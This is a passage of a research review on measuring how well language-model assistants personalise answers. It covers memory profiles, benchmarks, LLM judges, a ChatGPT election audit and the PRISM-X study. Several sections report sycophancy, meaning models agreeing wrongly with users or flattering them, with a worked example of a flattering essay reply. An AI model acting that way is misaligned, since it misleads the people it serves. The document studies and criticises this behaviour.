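The average is therefore a poor guide to how any particular assistant behaves. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed too readily with everybody, so the profile made little difference, while Claude 4.6 Opus rarely did so, with or without a profile. This spread also suggests that developers can give a model a profile without making it much more sycophantic.

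Adding someone else's profile had no clear effect, raising the rate by about a third of a point. The increase therefore depended on the profile belonging to the person asking, much as accuracy did in Xu and colleagues' swap. Models also responded to how open the user seemed to disagreement. Without any profile, they wrongly agreed with 34% of messages that signalled the user didn't want to hear disagreement, and with 14% of those that invited it.

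Only part of the effect was specific to the user. A long conversation full of personal detail raised misplaced agreement by about two points even when it came from a different persona, whereas a long conversation about mathematics and science slightly lowered it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect smaller effects in ordinary use, because the personas were synthetic, with unusually clear preferences, and the messages were written to elicit such agreement.

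Real chat histories can make models more sycophantic. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students and condensed them into memory profiles. They asked models for advice on personal dilemmas with and without the profiles. The profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change it significantly for GPT 5.1.

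The students also rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Giving the model access to a student's conversations brought the explanations closer to the student's views only when the model could infer the student's politics correctly. Jain and colleagues count this as sycophancy if it is excessive, but accept that deciding what is excessive is a value judgement. For example, both a conservative who gets a conservative account of a tax bill and a researcher testing for personalisation may consider it good service.

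### Remembered preferences that do not apply

A model can also fit its answer to the user's profile when the request calls for something else. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. An assistant that recommends fast tracks because it remembers this preference has misunderstood the request.

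The RPEval benchmark pairs everyday requests with stored preferences. The model must decide whether to ignore each preference, use it alongside general suggestions or let it determine the answer. When a request came with one irrelevant preference, people ignored it 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%. When a request came with three to eight irrelevant preferences, the models ignored all of them in at most 12% of cases, compared with 75% for people. The prompts had told the models to judge whether each preference applied. Failing to use a relevant preference was rare.

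Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. They tested four models, which is too few to establish that, especially since the smallest was the worst at ignoring a single preference. The newest model was GPT-5, released in 2025, so the figures may not describe current assistants.

Their remedy is to have the model consider how the user would have worded the request if the preference mattered. Someone who wanted lively music would probably have asked for it, and would not have mentioned sleep. When requests came with several preferences, this method handled every preference correctly 24% of the time, compared with 7% for the best of the simpler prompts. It also fixed about 80% of the failures the researchers had collected from a commercial assistant. Much of the problem therefore seems to be how models use what they know about a person,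 and better prompting can improve that without any ratings from that person.

### An answer that fits the profile and fails the user

In one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' messages, a high-school student applying to college asks whether their essay, due in three days, is on the right track. The essay is built around a statistic that colleges with gender-inclusive housing have fewer student mental-health crises. The student is "pretty sure" that the statistic came from a reputable site, but the researchers marked it as unsupported.

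Suppose the model replies that this is a powerful choice for someone who cares about campus life, suggests opening with the statistic and offers a three-day plan for polishing the essay. The reply reflects the student's goal, values and deadline, so a rater scoring fit to the profile would probably rate it highly. But it encourages the student to send an admissions office a claim that may be false. A better reply would still draw on the student's profile, but it would warn that the statistic may be wrong and show how to rebuild the essay around personal experience in the time left.

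A test that counts any change in replies between users as success would reward flattery. The swap test might reward it too, because it measures what users like. If two applicants each prefer the reply that flatters their own essay, both will like the swapped replies less, and the result will look like personal fit. People may well prefer flattering replies. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

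A model that learns from a user's own ratings could learn exactly which kind of flattery works on that user, which is a problem for those who want to keep individual ratings in training. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement most strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief are likely to prefer answers that agree with it. No one has tested this conjecture directly. If it is right, ratings from people who judge on somebody else's behalf, as InstructGPT's contractors did, would favour agreement less than users' own ratings do.

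Sycophancy is also evidence against the broadest form of the case against pooling, because it shows that a pooled model can make its answers depend on who is asking. But the model can do this by applying one rule to everybody, "agree with the user", using views that are visible in the prompt, so sycophancy is not evidence that it can serve tastes users never mention. Sycophancy only partly supports the view that a pooled model can adapt to what it is told, since it shows that the model uses the information but not that it uses it well.

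What users say can also make a model less sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, adding an explicit request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation. When they used the preference model to choose among candidate answers, the chosen answers were less sycophantic with the request than without it, although the model's training had not changed.

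## Measuring personalisation without ratings from each user

Users are the best judges of whether an answer suits them, but researchers can seldom ask them. Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025) argue in *ExPerT* that only the person who wrote a prompt can reliably assess the answer, and that bringing the same people back for every study is infeasible. Old ratings are of limited use because they apply to the answers people saw, and each new model produces different answers. Comparing ten methods on 20 requests from each of 100 users would take 20,000 ratings, and twice as many if users also had to rate an answer written for someone else each time. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) call human ratings the gold standard in *PersonalLLM* but consider them impractical to collect throughout a system's development.

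Without ratings from each user, researchers measure personalisation indirectly, using a language model, a formula, a stranger or something the user once wrote in place of the user's own judgement. The resulting scores may reflect the general quality of an answer more than how well it suits the user.

### Separating fit from quality

Suppose users A and B ask the same question and both give each of three answers a score out of ten. The first answer, g, is generic and written without information about either user. Of the other two, y_A is tailored to A and y_B to B.

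| | Generic answer | A's tailored answer | B's tailored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A's score | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| User B's score | 6 | 7.5 | 8 |

A study that compared tailored answers with generic ones would report a gain of 2 points. But each user would have gained 1.5 points from the other's answer too, so only 0.5 comes from getting the right person's answer. If s_A(y) is A's score for answer y, the two quantities are

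gain over generic = ½[s_A(y_A) − s_A(g) + s_B(y_B) − s_B(g)] = 2

own versus other = ½[s_A(y_A) − s_A(y_B) + s_B(y_B) − s_B(y_A)] = 0.5

The second is the swap test, averaged over the two users. The remaining 1.5 points could come from any general effect of tailoring on answers. For example, a model with a profile in its prompt may write longer answers or give more concrete advice.

The result also depends on who the other user is. If A and B are both beginners, both may benefit from plain language that the generic answer lacked. That benefit comes from adapting to who they are, but it is included in the 1.5 points because they share it. If the researchers had compared A with an expert, the benefit would have counted as fit. Comparing each user with many others reduces this dependence.

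*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a model adjusted to each user with the unadjusted model and with versions adjusted to other users. The method estimates from a user's past feedback how that user tends to want answers changed, then shifts the model's internal activity in that direction. It was tested on 40 simulated users based on LinkedIn profiles, and a language model that had read each user's profile judged the answers. With the best settings, the adjusted version of Qwen3-8B led the unadjusted one by 241 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which means winning about 80% of comparisons. A user's own adjustment led other users' adjustments by only 32 to 72 points, which means winning about 55–60%. The second test covered only five users, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the gain would have remained with another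 user's adjustment.

Swapping one person's data for another's can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to taste. If a food writer's old headlines replace a sports reporter's, for example, the model may write worse sports headlines simply because it no longer has examples of them. *Less Is Personal* (2026) addresses this by replacing a user's records with similar ones from other people, and also uses random replacements and swaps of whole profiles. People in the study answered separate questions about whether an output was faithful to the task, whether it matched the user's style and which output they preferred overall, so that an answer would not count as personalised just because it was competent.

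### A language model that reads the profile

The cheapest indirect measure is to ask an LLM judge how well an answer fits the user's profile. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini reads the user's past interactions, the current request, a reference answer and the answer under test. It then scores the answer from 1 to 10 on how personal the content is and, separately, on the presentation.

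*LUNAR* (2026) instead compares two answers, one written with access to records of the user's behaviour and one without. A judge, not knowing which is which, scores each answer on how much of the relevant evidence about the user it covers and how far it turns that evidence into advice that isn't generic. Because the answer written without the records is generic, this design measures the equivalent of the 2 points in the example and cannot isolate the 0.5.

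The judge estimates how well an answer suits the person described in the profile. This estimate matches the user's own opinion only if the profile includes everything that matters and the judge weighs it as the user would. However, a judge can make an own-versus-other comparison with very little effort, by reading user A's profile and scoring both the answer given to A and the answer given to B.

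*Apollonion* (2024) proposed an early version of this comparison, in which a profile should match its own answer better than it matches answers written for other profiles. The paper also points out that an answer that merely repeated the profile would score highest. Less blatant cases are probably more common. Suppose a nurse asks how to get coffee out of a shirt, and the model opens with "As a busy nurse, you'll want something quick" before giving the standard advice. A judge looking for signs of personalisation may prefer this to the standard advice alone. Swapping profiles would not expose the problem, because the opening matches the nurse's profile better than an accountant's.

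Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating LLM Personalization via Semantic Constraint Verification* that LLM judges are expensive and their scores are hard to interpret. They instead check answers against the user's requirements, using a model that predicts whether one text implies another. Their method classifies answers as personalised, generic, sycophantic or failed, so flattery is not counted as personalisation. It ran up to 2,100 times faster than an LLM judge.

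### Simulated users made from reward models

Zollo and colleagues replace the user with a formula. Their benchmark, PersonalLLM, has 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight answers each, written by strong models of 2024 such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Using only capable models was meant to leave differences that are mostly matters of taste. Ten existing reward models score every answer, and each simulated user is a set of weights on those ten models:

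R_i(x, y) = w_i1 RM₁(x, y) + w_i2 RM₂(x, y) + … + w_i10 RM₁₀(x, y)

Here R_i is user i's score for answer y to prompt x, and the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose there are only two reward models. The first scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, while the second scores A at 0 and B at 3. A user who puts 80% of the weight on the first model prefers A, by 1.6 to 1.4, while one who puts 30% on it prefers B, by 2.4 to 0.6.

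Zollo and colleagues draw each user's weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, with a parameter α that controls how much the users differ. When α is very small, nearly every user's preferences match one of the ten reward models, and when it is large, all users have about the same mixture and so about the same tastes. Among 1,000 users drawn with small values of α, the most popular answer won a majority of votes on only about half the prompts. When a reward model instead scored the answers for 1,000 written personas, the top answer won a majority on nearly 90% of prompts, so varying the persona changed the scores much less than varying the weights did.

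Because the formula can score any new answer, researchers can run as many tests as they like, including exact own-versus-other comparisons. This makes it well suited to testing whether a method can learn a hidden taste from a few choices. In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues gave a small Llama model up to five examples of answers that a simulated user had liked or disliked. Answers the user liked helped most, but even the answers the user liked least, mislabelled as favourites, led to better results than no examples. The researchers attribute this to the fact that even the disliked answers came from models stronger than the small Llama. Someone who saw only the gain over no examples might have mistaken it for personalisation.

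A more basic limitation of PersonalLLM is that its simulated users can have only a limited range of tastes. Each user's preferences are a weighted mixture of ten reward models' scores, and the weights are never negative, so if all ten models score A above B, every user prefers A. The models are ordinary RLHF reward models that take no information about the user as input, and a minority taste missing from all ten cannot reappear in a mixture of them. PersonalLLM is therefore a poor test of whether pooling has erased such tastes.

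Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users closely resemble people. They compare the benchmark to ImageNet, an artificial test of image recognition that includes telling 120 breeds of dog apart. Few people need a system that can do that, but methods that did well on ImageNet also did well in real applications. Whether the same will be true of PersonalLLM has to be tested.

### Strangers who judge on the user's behalf

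Other people can also judge answers on the user's behalf. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built the PersonaFeedback benchmark by expanding 20 real user profiles into 1,700 personas and keeping 200. Each persona has a set of questions, some specific to it and some more general. Language models answered the questions with the relevant parts of the persona, with 80% of it hidden, or with none of it. Nine annotators then chose the answer that best matched the persona and was most helpful, and the benchmark counts the majority's choice as correct.

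The finished benchmark has 8,298 cases. In each, the model under test reads a persona, a question and two answers, and has to pick the answer the annotators chose. In easy cases, the other answer is more general or fits poorly. For the medium and hard cases, the researchers had four models rewrite the answers, and the annotators chose between versions of similar quality. The researchers labelled the cases with more annotator agreement as medium and the rest as hard.

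GPT-4.1 had the highest overall accuracy, 80.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. No model exceeded 71.5% on the hard cases. Models did consistently better with the persona than without it, but snippets retrieved from the persona's past reading and activity helped little or not at all. Tao and colleagues give the example of a user from north-east China who asks what to eat after skiing. The retrieved snippets covered diets for losing fat but did not mention where the user came from, which mattered for advice about food in a cold region.

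The annotators' choices show what outsiders think would suit a person with a given description. That may be close enough for many questions, since most people know that a vegetarian doesn't want a steakhouse. But two people with the same job, age and hobbies can want different answers, and the annotators can't tell which of them is asking. The researchers also discarded rewritten pairs on which the annotators agreed too little. This removed careless judgements, but probably also cases where the right choice depends on something only the user would know, so the remaining choices are closer to a shared idea of what suits a certain type of person.

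Annotators were told to consider both fit and helpfulness, so their choices mix the two. This matters most in the easy cases. Tao and colleagues used an existing reward model to estimate how verbose each answer was. The more verbose answer was the annotators' choice in 84% of easy cases with persona-specific questions and 82% of those with general questions. The best models scored above 90%, but evidently most of that was possible without reading the persona. In the hard cases, the more verbose answer was the annotators' choice only 61% and 67% of the time, respectively, so these cases are a better test of personalisation.

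PersonaFeedback also does not test whether a model can write a suitable answer, so a high score shows only that the model can recognise one.

### Predicting what the user wrote

Researchers can also do without judges by hiding something a person wrote or chose and testing whether a model can predict it from the rest of that person's record. In *LaMP*, Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023) set up seven such tasks. The model chooses a label in three of them and writes text in the other four. According to *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026), the tasks include guessing which of two papers a researcher would cite, how many stars a shopper gave a product, and what headline a journalist wrote for an article. The average record ranges from about 16 tweets per person to more than 180 reviews.

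*Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) describes two ways of dividing the data. In a user split, the test uses people who are not in the training data, so a method has to work for new users. In a time split, a method learns from people's early records and predicts their later behaviour, which also tests whether their habits lasted.

For the writing tasks, the usual measure is ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences two texts share. Suppose a journalist's real headline was "Heat your home for less". The prediction "Heat your home for nothing" contains four of its five words but makes a false promise. "Cut your fuel costs" contains only one of the five but means nearly the same. The misleading headline would score much higher on ROUGE. Salemi, Killingback and Zamani try to avoid this in ExPerT by having a language model extract the points each text makes, along with the passages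 that support them, and then match the points instead of the words.

LaMP's great advantage is that its data come from things real people did for their own purposes, so nobody has to guess what a user would like. A model also can't do well just by being generally helpful if the user's actual headline was odd. But these tests assume that people want a model to write what they would have written, which is reasonable for a tool that drafts someone's tweets but less so for an assistant that answers their questions. Wang and colleagues point out that a person who writes a terse prompt may not want a terse answer. The 15–30% gains on LaMP that Gârbacea cites are therefore gains in predicting people's behaviour and don't imply that users would be 15–30% more satisfied.

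### Checklists of what the user wanted

People who post questions on public forums often explain why they are asking. Someone who wants to know which guitar to buy might add that they have small hands and live in a flat with thin walls. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) uses such explanations to draw up a checklist of needs for each question. The model under test sees the question and the person's earlier posts but not the explanation, and a language model scores its answer against the checklist. A good answer to the guitar question would have to cover small hands and quiet practice. Models given the person's earlier posts scored up to 39% higher than models without them.

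The checklist comes from the user's own words about the specific question, so the judge does not have to work out what a profile implies. The main assumption is that people mention most of what they want, but they may well not mention the tone or length they prefer.

Almost anyone would want some of the items on a checklist, such as a price. A model can satisfy these without knowing anything about the user, so the score again mixes fit to the user with general quality. Su, Liu and colleagues, in *CoPA*, looked instead for cases where an individual's choice went against the community's consensus. They derived six factors from these cases and used them to build a benchmark with 1,985 user profiles. This approach focuses on what is distinctive about a person, though some of these choices may be passing whims.

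### A reward-model test that withheld the profile

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, used these checklists to test whether reward models can identify which of two answers suits a user. They took 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user, and had Gemini 3 Flash write two answers to each, one meant to satisfy the user's checklist and the other to avoid it. Five annotators scored all the answers, and Gemini rewrote those they found unsatisfactory. A reward model passes a case if it ranks the answer that follows the checklist higher.

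Gemini 3 Flash, the model that had written the answers, achieved the highest accuracy, 75.94%, on the lifestyle questions. It scored 72.36% on arts and 75.51% on society. Ma and colleagues present these results as evidence that the best reward models struggle with personalisation.

However, the reward models in this test saw only the question and the two answers, not the user's profile. The 75.94% therefore shows how often a model can pick the answer written for a user without seeing that user's profile, not how well it adapts to the user. If the two answers differed only in personal fit, and users' needs could not be predicted from their questions, this figure would be about 50%.

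Ma and colleagues attribute the higher figure to an overlap between personal needs and general good sense. In one case, the checklist called for advice on talking to a supervisor, which most people would consider sensible to include. Differences in general quality may also have contributed to the higher figure. The table gives the range of the annotators' average scores, out of 5, across the three subjects.

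| | Answers that follow the checklist | Answers that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit to the checklist | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The preferred and rejected answers differ by far the most in how well they fit the user, as the researchers intended. But the rejected answers are also somewhat worse in every other respect, so a reward model that responds only to quality would do better than chance. Style also differs enough that a simple classifier using only the frequency of words like "the" and "of" could identify the preferred answer up to 65% of the time.

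The rejected answers also differ from the other person's answer in a swap test, because an answer that deliberately avoids what the asker needed might not suit anybody. Comparing the answer written for the user with one written for a different person who asked the same question would be a closer test of fit.

Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues added profiles made up of ten of the user's earlier posts. They think this is because ordinary reward models are never trained on such material. They then trained a separate model to predict the checklist from the profile and the question. Given these predictions instead of the raw profile, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than they had with no information about the user. With the true checklist, Gemini 3 Flash was right 98–99% of the time. Applying a stated need is evidently easy for such a model, and most of the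 difficulty lies in inferring the need from someone's history. Xu and colleagues similarly found that a model can use what people say about themselves much better than what their choices imply.

Raw profiles sometimes helped. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned reward models by five methods, with and without a description of the user. The description raised accuracy in 12 of 15 tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. For two of the methods, the version without the description still received other context about the user, so these comparisons are hard to interpret.

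A benchmark for reward models is most useful if the models that score well on it also lead to better answers. To check this, Ma and colleagues used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a very small language model, and then to train that language model by reinforcement learning. An LLM judge scored the resulting answers against the checklists. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark and the quality of the answers was 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For the older PersonalRewardBench, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

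Six models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor of practical performance. If the order of the six were random, a correlation of at least 0.37 would occur about a quarter of the time, and one of at least 0.26 about a third of the time. The least accurate reward model on the benchmark, whose accuracy was close to chance, produced the second-best answers in both tests. The reported margins of error for each model's accuracy are narrow because the benchmark has many questions, which does not make up for testing so few models.

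### An audit of ChatGPT with memory on and off

Unlike these tests, the Princeton-based Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit of a commercial product as people use it, with whatever it has stored about them. In the last four days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT questions from their own accounts about candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote.

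ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so a single answer with memory and a single answer without it would differ anyway. The extension therefore asked every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans). They saw all four answers in random order, without knowing which ones had used memory. The effect of memory is then

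average gap between an "on" answer and an "off" answer − average gap between two answers with the same setting

The second term is the noise floor, the difference expected from chance alone. Suppose the answers to one question score −1 and −2 with memory on, and 0 both times with memory off. The four gaps between on and off scores are 1, 1, 2 and 2, averaging 1.5. The gaps within each setting are 1 and 0, averaging 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from 1.5 gives an effect of 1 point.

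Over the whole audit, the slant of answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than chance would explain, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party when memory was on. Both effects were statistically significant, though the second less clearly. Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT, so the shift towards their party must have come from clues in earlier conversations.

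These average effects are small, but individual answers could change much more. When a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote, one answer with memory off scored 0, while one with memory on scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting made such a recommendation, both with memory on. The slant seems to have come mostly from what the answers emphasised. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes the project's finding that answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

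The results are preliminary and may change as the Algorithms+Elections Project refines its data and methods. Even with memory off, a model can often still access the user's name and approximate location. The audit therefore measures the effect of memory and could miss other ways in which answers depend on who is asking.

It also measures how much the answers depend on the user, not whether they benefit the user. A Democrat who receives answers that lean towards the Democrats may be getting information on the issues they care about, or sycophancy. Either would produce the same shift in slant. To find out which answers served people better, researchers would have to ask the participants or check whether they ended up better informed.

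Simpler measures of variety have the same limitation. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, for example, counts how many different films a model recommends across 100 responses.

### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge shown a profile | Whether an answer matches a description of the user | Rewards needless mentions of the profile |
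| Simulated users made from reward models | Whether a method can learn different tastes from a few choices | Leaves out tastes that no reward model in the mixture has |
| Outside annotators shown a profile | Whether other people think an answer suits someone of that description | Mistakes what is typical of a group for what the individual wants |
| Prediction of the user's own writing | Whether a model has picked up a real person's habits | Assumes that users want to be imitated |
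| Checklist from the user's explanation | Whether an answer covers needs the user described | Counts needs that everyone has and omits unstated ones |
| Tailored against generic answer | Whether tailoring improves answers overall | Counts general quality as fit |
| Own against other person's answer | How much of the improvement is specific to the user | Misses benefits that both users share |
| Memory on against memory off, with repeats | Whether a product's answers depend on stored information about the user | Cannot distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones |

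## Testing indirect measures against people

Researchers have to compare an indirect measure with people's own judgements to find out how far it misleads, and few do. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 personalisation papers from a 2025 conference on language technology. Seventeen relied on LLM judges, and only two ran studies with a system's real users.

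### Predicting a person's choices

In an early check, Dong, Hu and Collier (*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, 2024) gave GPT-4 and three other models a profile of a real person and two responses, asked which response the person had preferred, and compared their answers with the person's actual choice. Random guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 was right 73% of the time on PRISM, 64% on questions from US opinion polls and 59% on reactions to distressing news stories. It reached 95% on a fourth dataset, but one of the two options there openly reflected something in the profile, so the task was closer to matching texts than to judging taste.

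Dong and colleagues blame the profiles, which often leave out whatever matters for the question. It is hard to predict what someone likes to drink, for example, from knowing that they are a doctor. The researchers therefore asked the models to rate their certainty from 1 to 100. When GPT-4 rated its certainty at 80 or more, it was right 91% of the time on PRISM and 80% on the opinion polls. But those cases made up only 12% and 16% of the two datasets, respectively, and the news stories had only four. GPT-3.5's stated certainty did not predict its accuracy.

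The PRISM result may also have little to do with the individual. When the researchers reduced the profile to the person's religion, GPT-4 was still right 73% of the time. They suggest that one of the two answers was often so much better that the preferred choice was obvious whoever was asking. On the opinion polls, where no answer is better than another, the same change lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about five points.

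Human judges given the same profiles were about as accurate as GPT-4: on 300 of the poll questions, the majority view of three crowdworkers matched the person's real answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. The profiles therefore seem to limit accuracy more than the choice of judge does, which is a problem for any benchmark that treats outside annotators' choices as correct.

An obvious improvement is to replace the profile with the person's own earlier judgements. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. Annotators could pick either answer or stay neutral. They then watched a replay of their work and explained their reasons aloud. With eight of a person's judgements and explanations in its prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly predicted 58.1% of that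 person's other judgements on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, gains of 9.9 and 5.8 points over the same model without the examples. Averaged over every model and setting in the study, the gains were only 2.8 and 1.4 points. Adding a record of what annotators had clicked on and how long they had looked at it usually made the predictions worse.

He and colleagues also ran a version of the swap test, using another annotator's examples. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so part of the gain was specific to the person. However, the simulations did not reliably beat a rule that always predicts the annotator's most common label. They were also less accurate for annotators who often disagreed with the others. Such simulators are therefore least dependable for people with unusual tastes, who probably have the most to gain from personalisation.

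### Judging answers written for somebody

Predicting a choice between two existing answers is a narrower task than judging whether tailoring has improved an answer. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) studied the broader task in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, using 550 real conversations from 50 users. They split personalisation into three steps and had human annotators check each one. A model extracts facts about the user from past conversations, decides which matter for a new request, and writes an answer that uses them.

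Extraction was less reliable on real conversations than on the synthetic ones that many benchmarks use. The most common error was overgeneralising. For example, a model concluded from one translation request that the user was learning French.

In the second step, three annotators and five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each of 3,969 facts should affect the answer to a particular request. Each annotator said yes to about 20% of them, while the models said yes to 40–60%. One smaller model, for example, judged that a user's creativity should affect an explanation of the difference between a musical mode and a scale. The models applied a fairly consistent standard, but it differed from the annotators'. Average agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between annotators and 0.30 between a model and an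 annotator.

For the third step, the models wrote one personalised answer, using only facts that most of the annotators considered relevant, and one generic answer. Annotators rated each pair from 1, a strong preference for the generic answer, to 5, a strong preference for the personalised one. In 54.6% of cases the score was 3 or less, so the personalised answer tied with or lost to the generic one, but the average was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalisation. All five LLM judges gave higher average scores, from 3.41 to 4.02.

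Some of this generosity arose because several of the judges gave higher scores to answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators were indifferent to such mentions. Models that often wrote this way also tended to reward it as judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned such facts in only 5% of its own answers and, unlike the annotators, marked other answers down for mentioning them.

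The judges' scores had rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.38 with the annotators' average ratings. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict the human ratings reached about 0.3. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33, so one would expect a similar fourth annotator to correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other three. The best automated judges were therefore not very far behind the result expected of another human annotator.

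The annotators, however, were three crowdworkers from the research platform Prolific, reading other people's conversations with a chatbot. They could say which answer seemed better for someone with a given interest or job, but not which one the user would have liked. The study is good evidence that LLM judges rate personalised answers more highly than outside readers do, but the users themselves might have rated those answers higher or lower than the annotators did.

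Balepur and colleagues asked users to assess MyScholarQA, a tool the team had built. It infers a researcher's interests from papers the researcher selects, suggests ways to tailor a report on the scientific literature, and then writes the report. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists brought their own papers and questions and judged 1,044 items in the results. They were satisfied with 73% of them. They also reported problems that the team's automated tests had missed, including profiles that overstated their expertise and suggestions that narrowed the question too much.

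The researchers then checked whether four LLM judges could predict these complaints. The judges had the same material as the users, along with a definition of the problem and six examples. Each item that a user disliked came with two that the same user liked, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None did significantly better than that. The test was demanding because the researchers picked one of the liked items to resemble the disliked one in style, but it did compare the judges' answers with the users' own opinions.

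### Raters who return as users

The largest test of this kind also compared pooled with individual ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back people who had rated chatbots' answers for the PRISM dataset in 2023, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, took part in 2025. PRISM records who gave each rating, so the researchers could train models with and without that information, then have the raters judge the results. Daily users of AI rose from 5% to 32% of the group between the two studies, but 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

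Each participant compared four versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta:

- The *base* model was the 8-billion-parameter version as Meta released it, which had already been through ordinary preference training.
- The *pooled* model had further training on all the PRISM ratings, without regard to who gave them.
- The *personalised* model had training on the same ratings with P-RLHF, which learns an embedding for each rater.
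- The *prompted* model had no further training, but its prompt described the participant. Some participants got the 8-billion-parameter version and others one with 70 billion. The description contained either demographic facts alone or those facts and GPT-4o's summary of the person's stated preferences and past ratings.

Participants did not know which model was which. They wrote an opening message, saw four answers and picked the one they preferred. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. Everyone did this four times, once on any subject they liked, once on their values, once on something controversial and once on their emotional wellbeing.

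| Model | Preferred first answer | Rating, compared with base | How likely it seemed to be personalised, compared with base | Weekly price, compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −3.9 | −$0.22 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +5.5 | +$0.33 |
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +7.0 | +$0.43 |

The personalised model came first on every measure in the table, but the pooled model had about three-quarters of the same lead over the base model in ratings. The personalised model's remaining lead over the pooled one, about 1.5 points out of 100, was statistically significant. In the rankings, the personalised model beat the pooled one in only 51% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 49% to 53%), so the two were practically level. Researchers who compared the personalised model only with the base model would have found a win rate of 59% and might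 have credited all of it to personalisation.

Kirk and colleagues raise two plausible reasons for such a small gap. People may mostly want the same things from a chatbot, or the pooled model may already have been adapting to them, because people who return to the same topics in the same style reveal some of their tastes in what they write. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also had no swap condition, in which participants would have tried a model carrying somebody else's embedding, so even the last 1.5 points may not all be due to personal fit.

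Length explains part of the preference for both trained models. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked. At that rate, the trained models' 49-character lead over the base model would multiply their odds by about 1.25. The actual factors were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalised one. After the researchers adjusted for length, the pooled model's advantage shrank more, and the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the base model.

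The prompted model's last place is only weak evidence against the view that a model can adapt to what it is told. Its shorter answers explain much of the penalty, and the researchers describe their prompts as unoptimised and the models as uncompetitive with leading ones. The prompts also described a person in general terms, which may have had little bearing on the question at hand. The result is better evidence about adding a profile to a modest model than about what a leading assistant can do with a clear request.

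People were also poor judges of whether a model knew anything about them. They thought the pooled model more likely to be personalised than the base model, although neither had any information about them beyond the conversation. The prompted model, which had a description of them, seemed less personalised than either. Among the first answers, the one participants liked best also felt the most personalised in 79% of trials. Asking users whether an answer feels tailored to them may therefore mostly measure how much they like it.

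People can also like an answer without benefiting from it. GPT-5.4 scored the two trained models about half a point higher for sycophancy than the others, on a ten-point scale. Among conversations of equal length, each extra point of sycophancy went with an increase of 2.3 points in participants' ratings. Each extra point for specific, concrete content went with an increase about twice as large.

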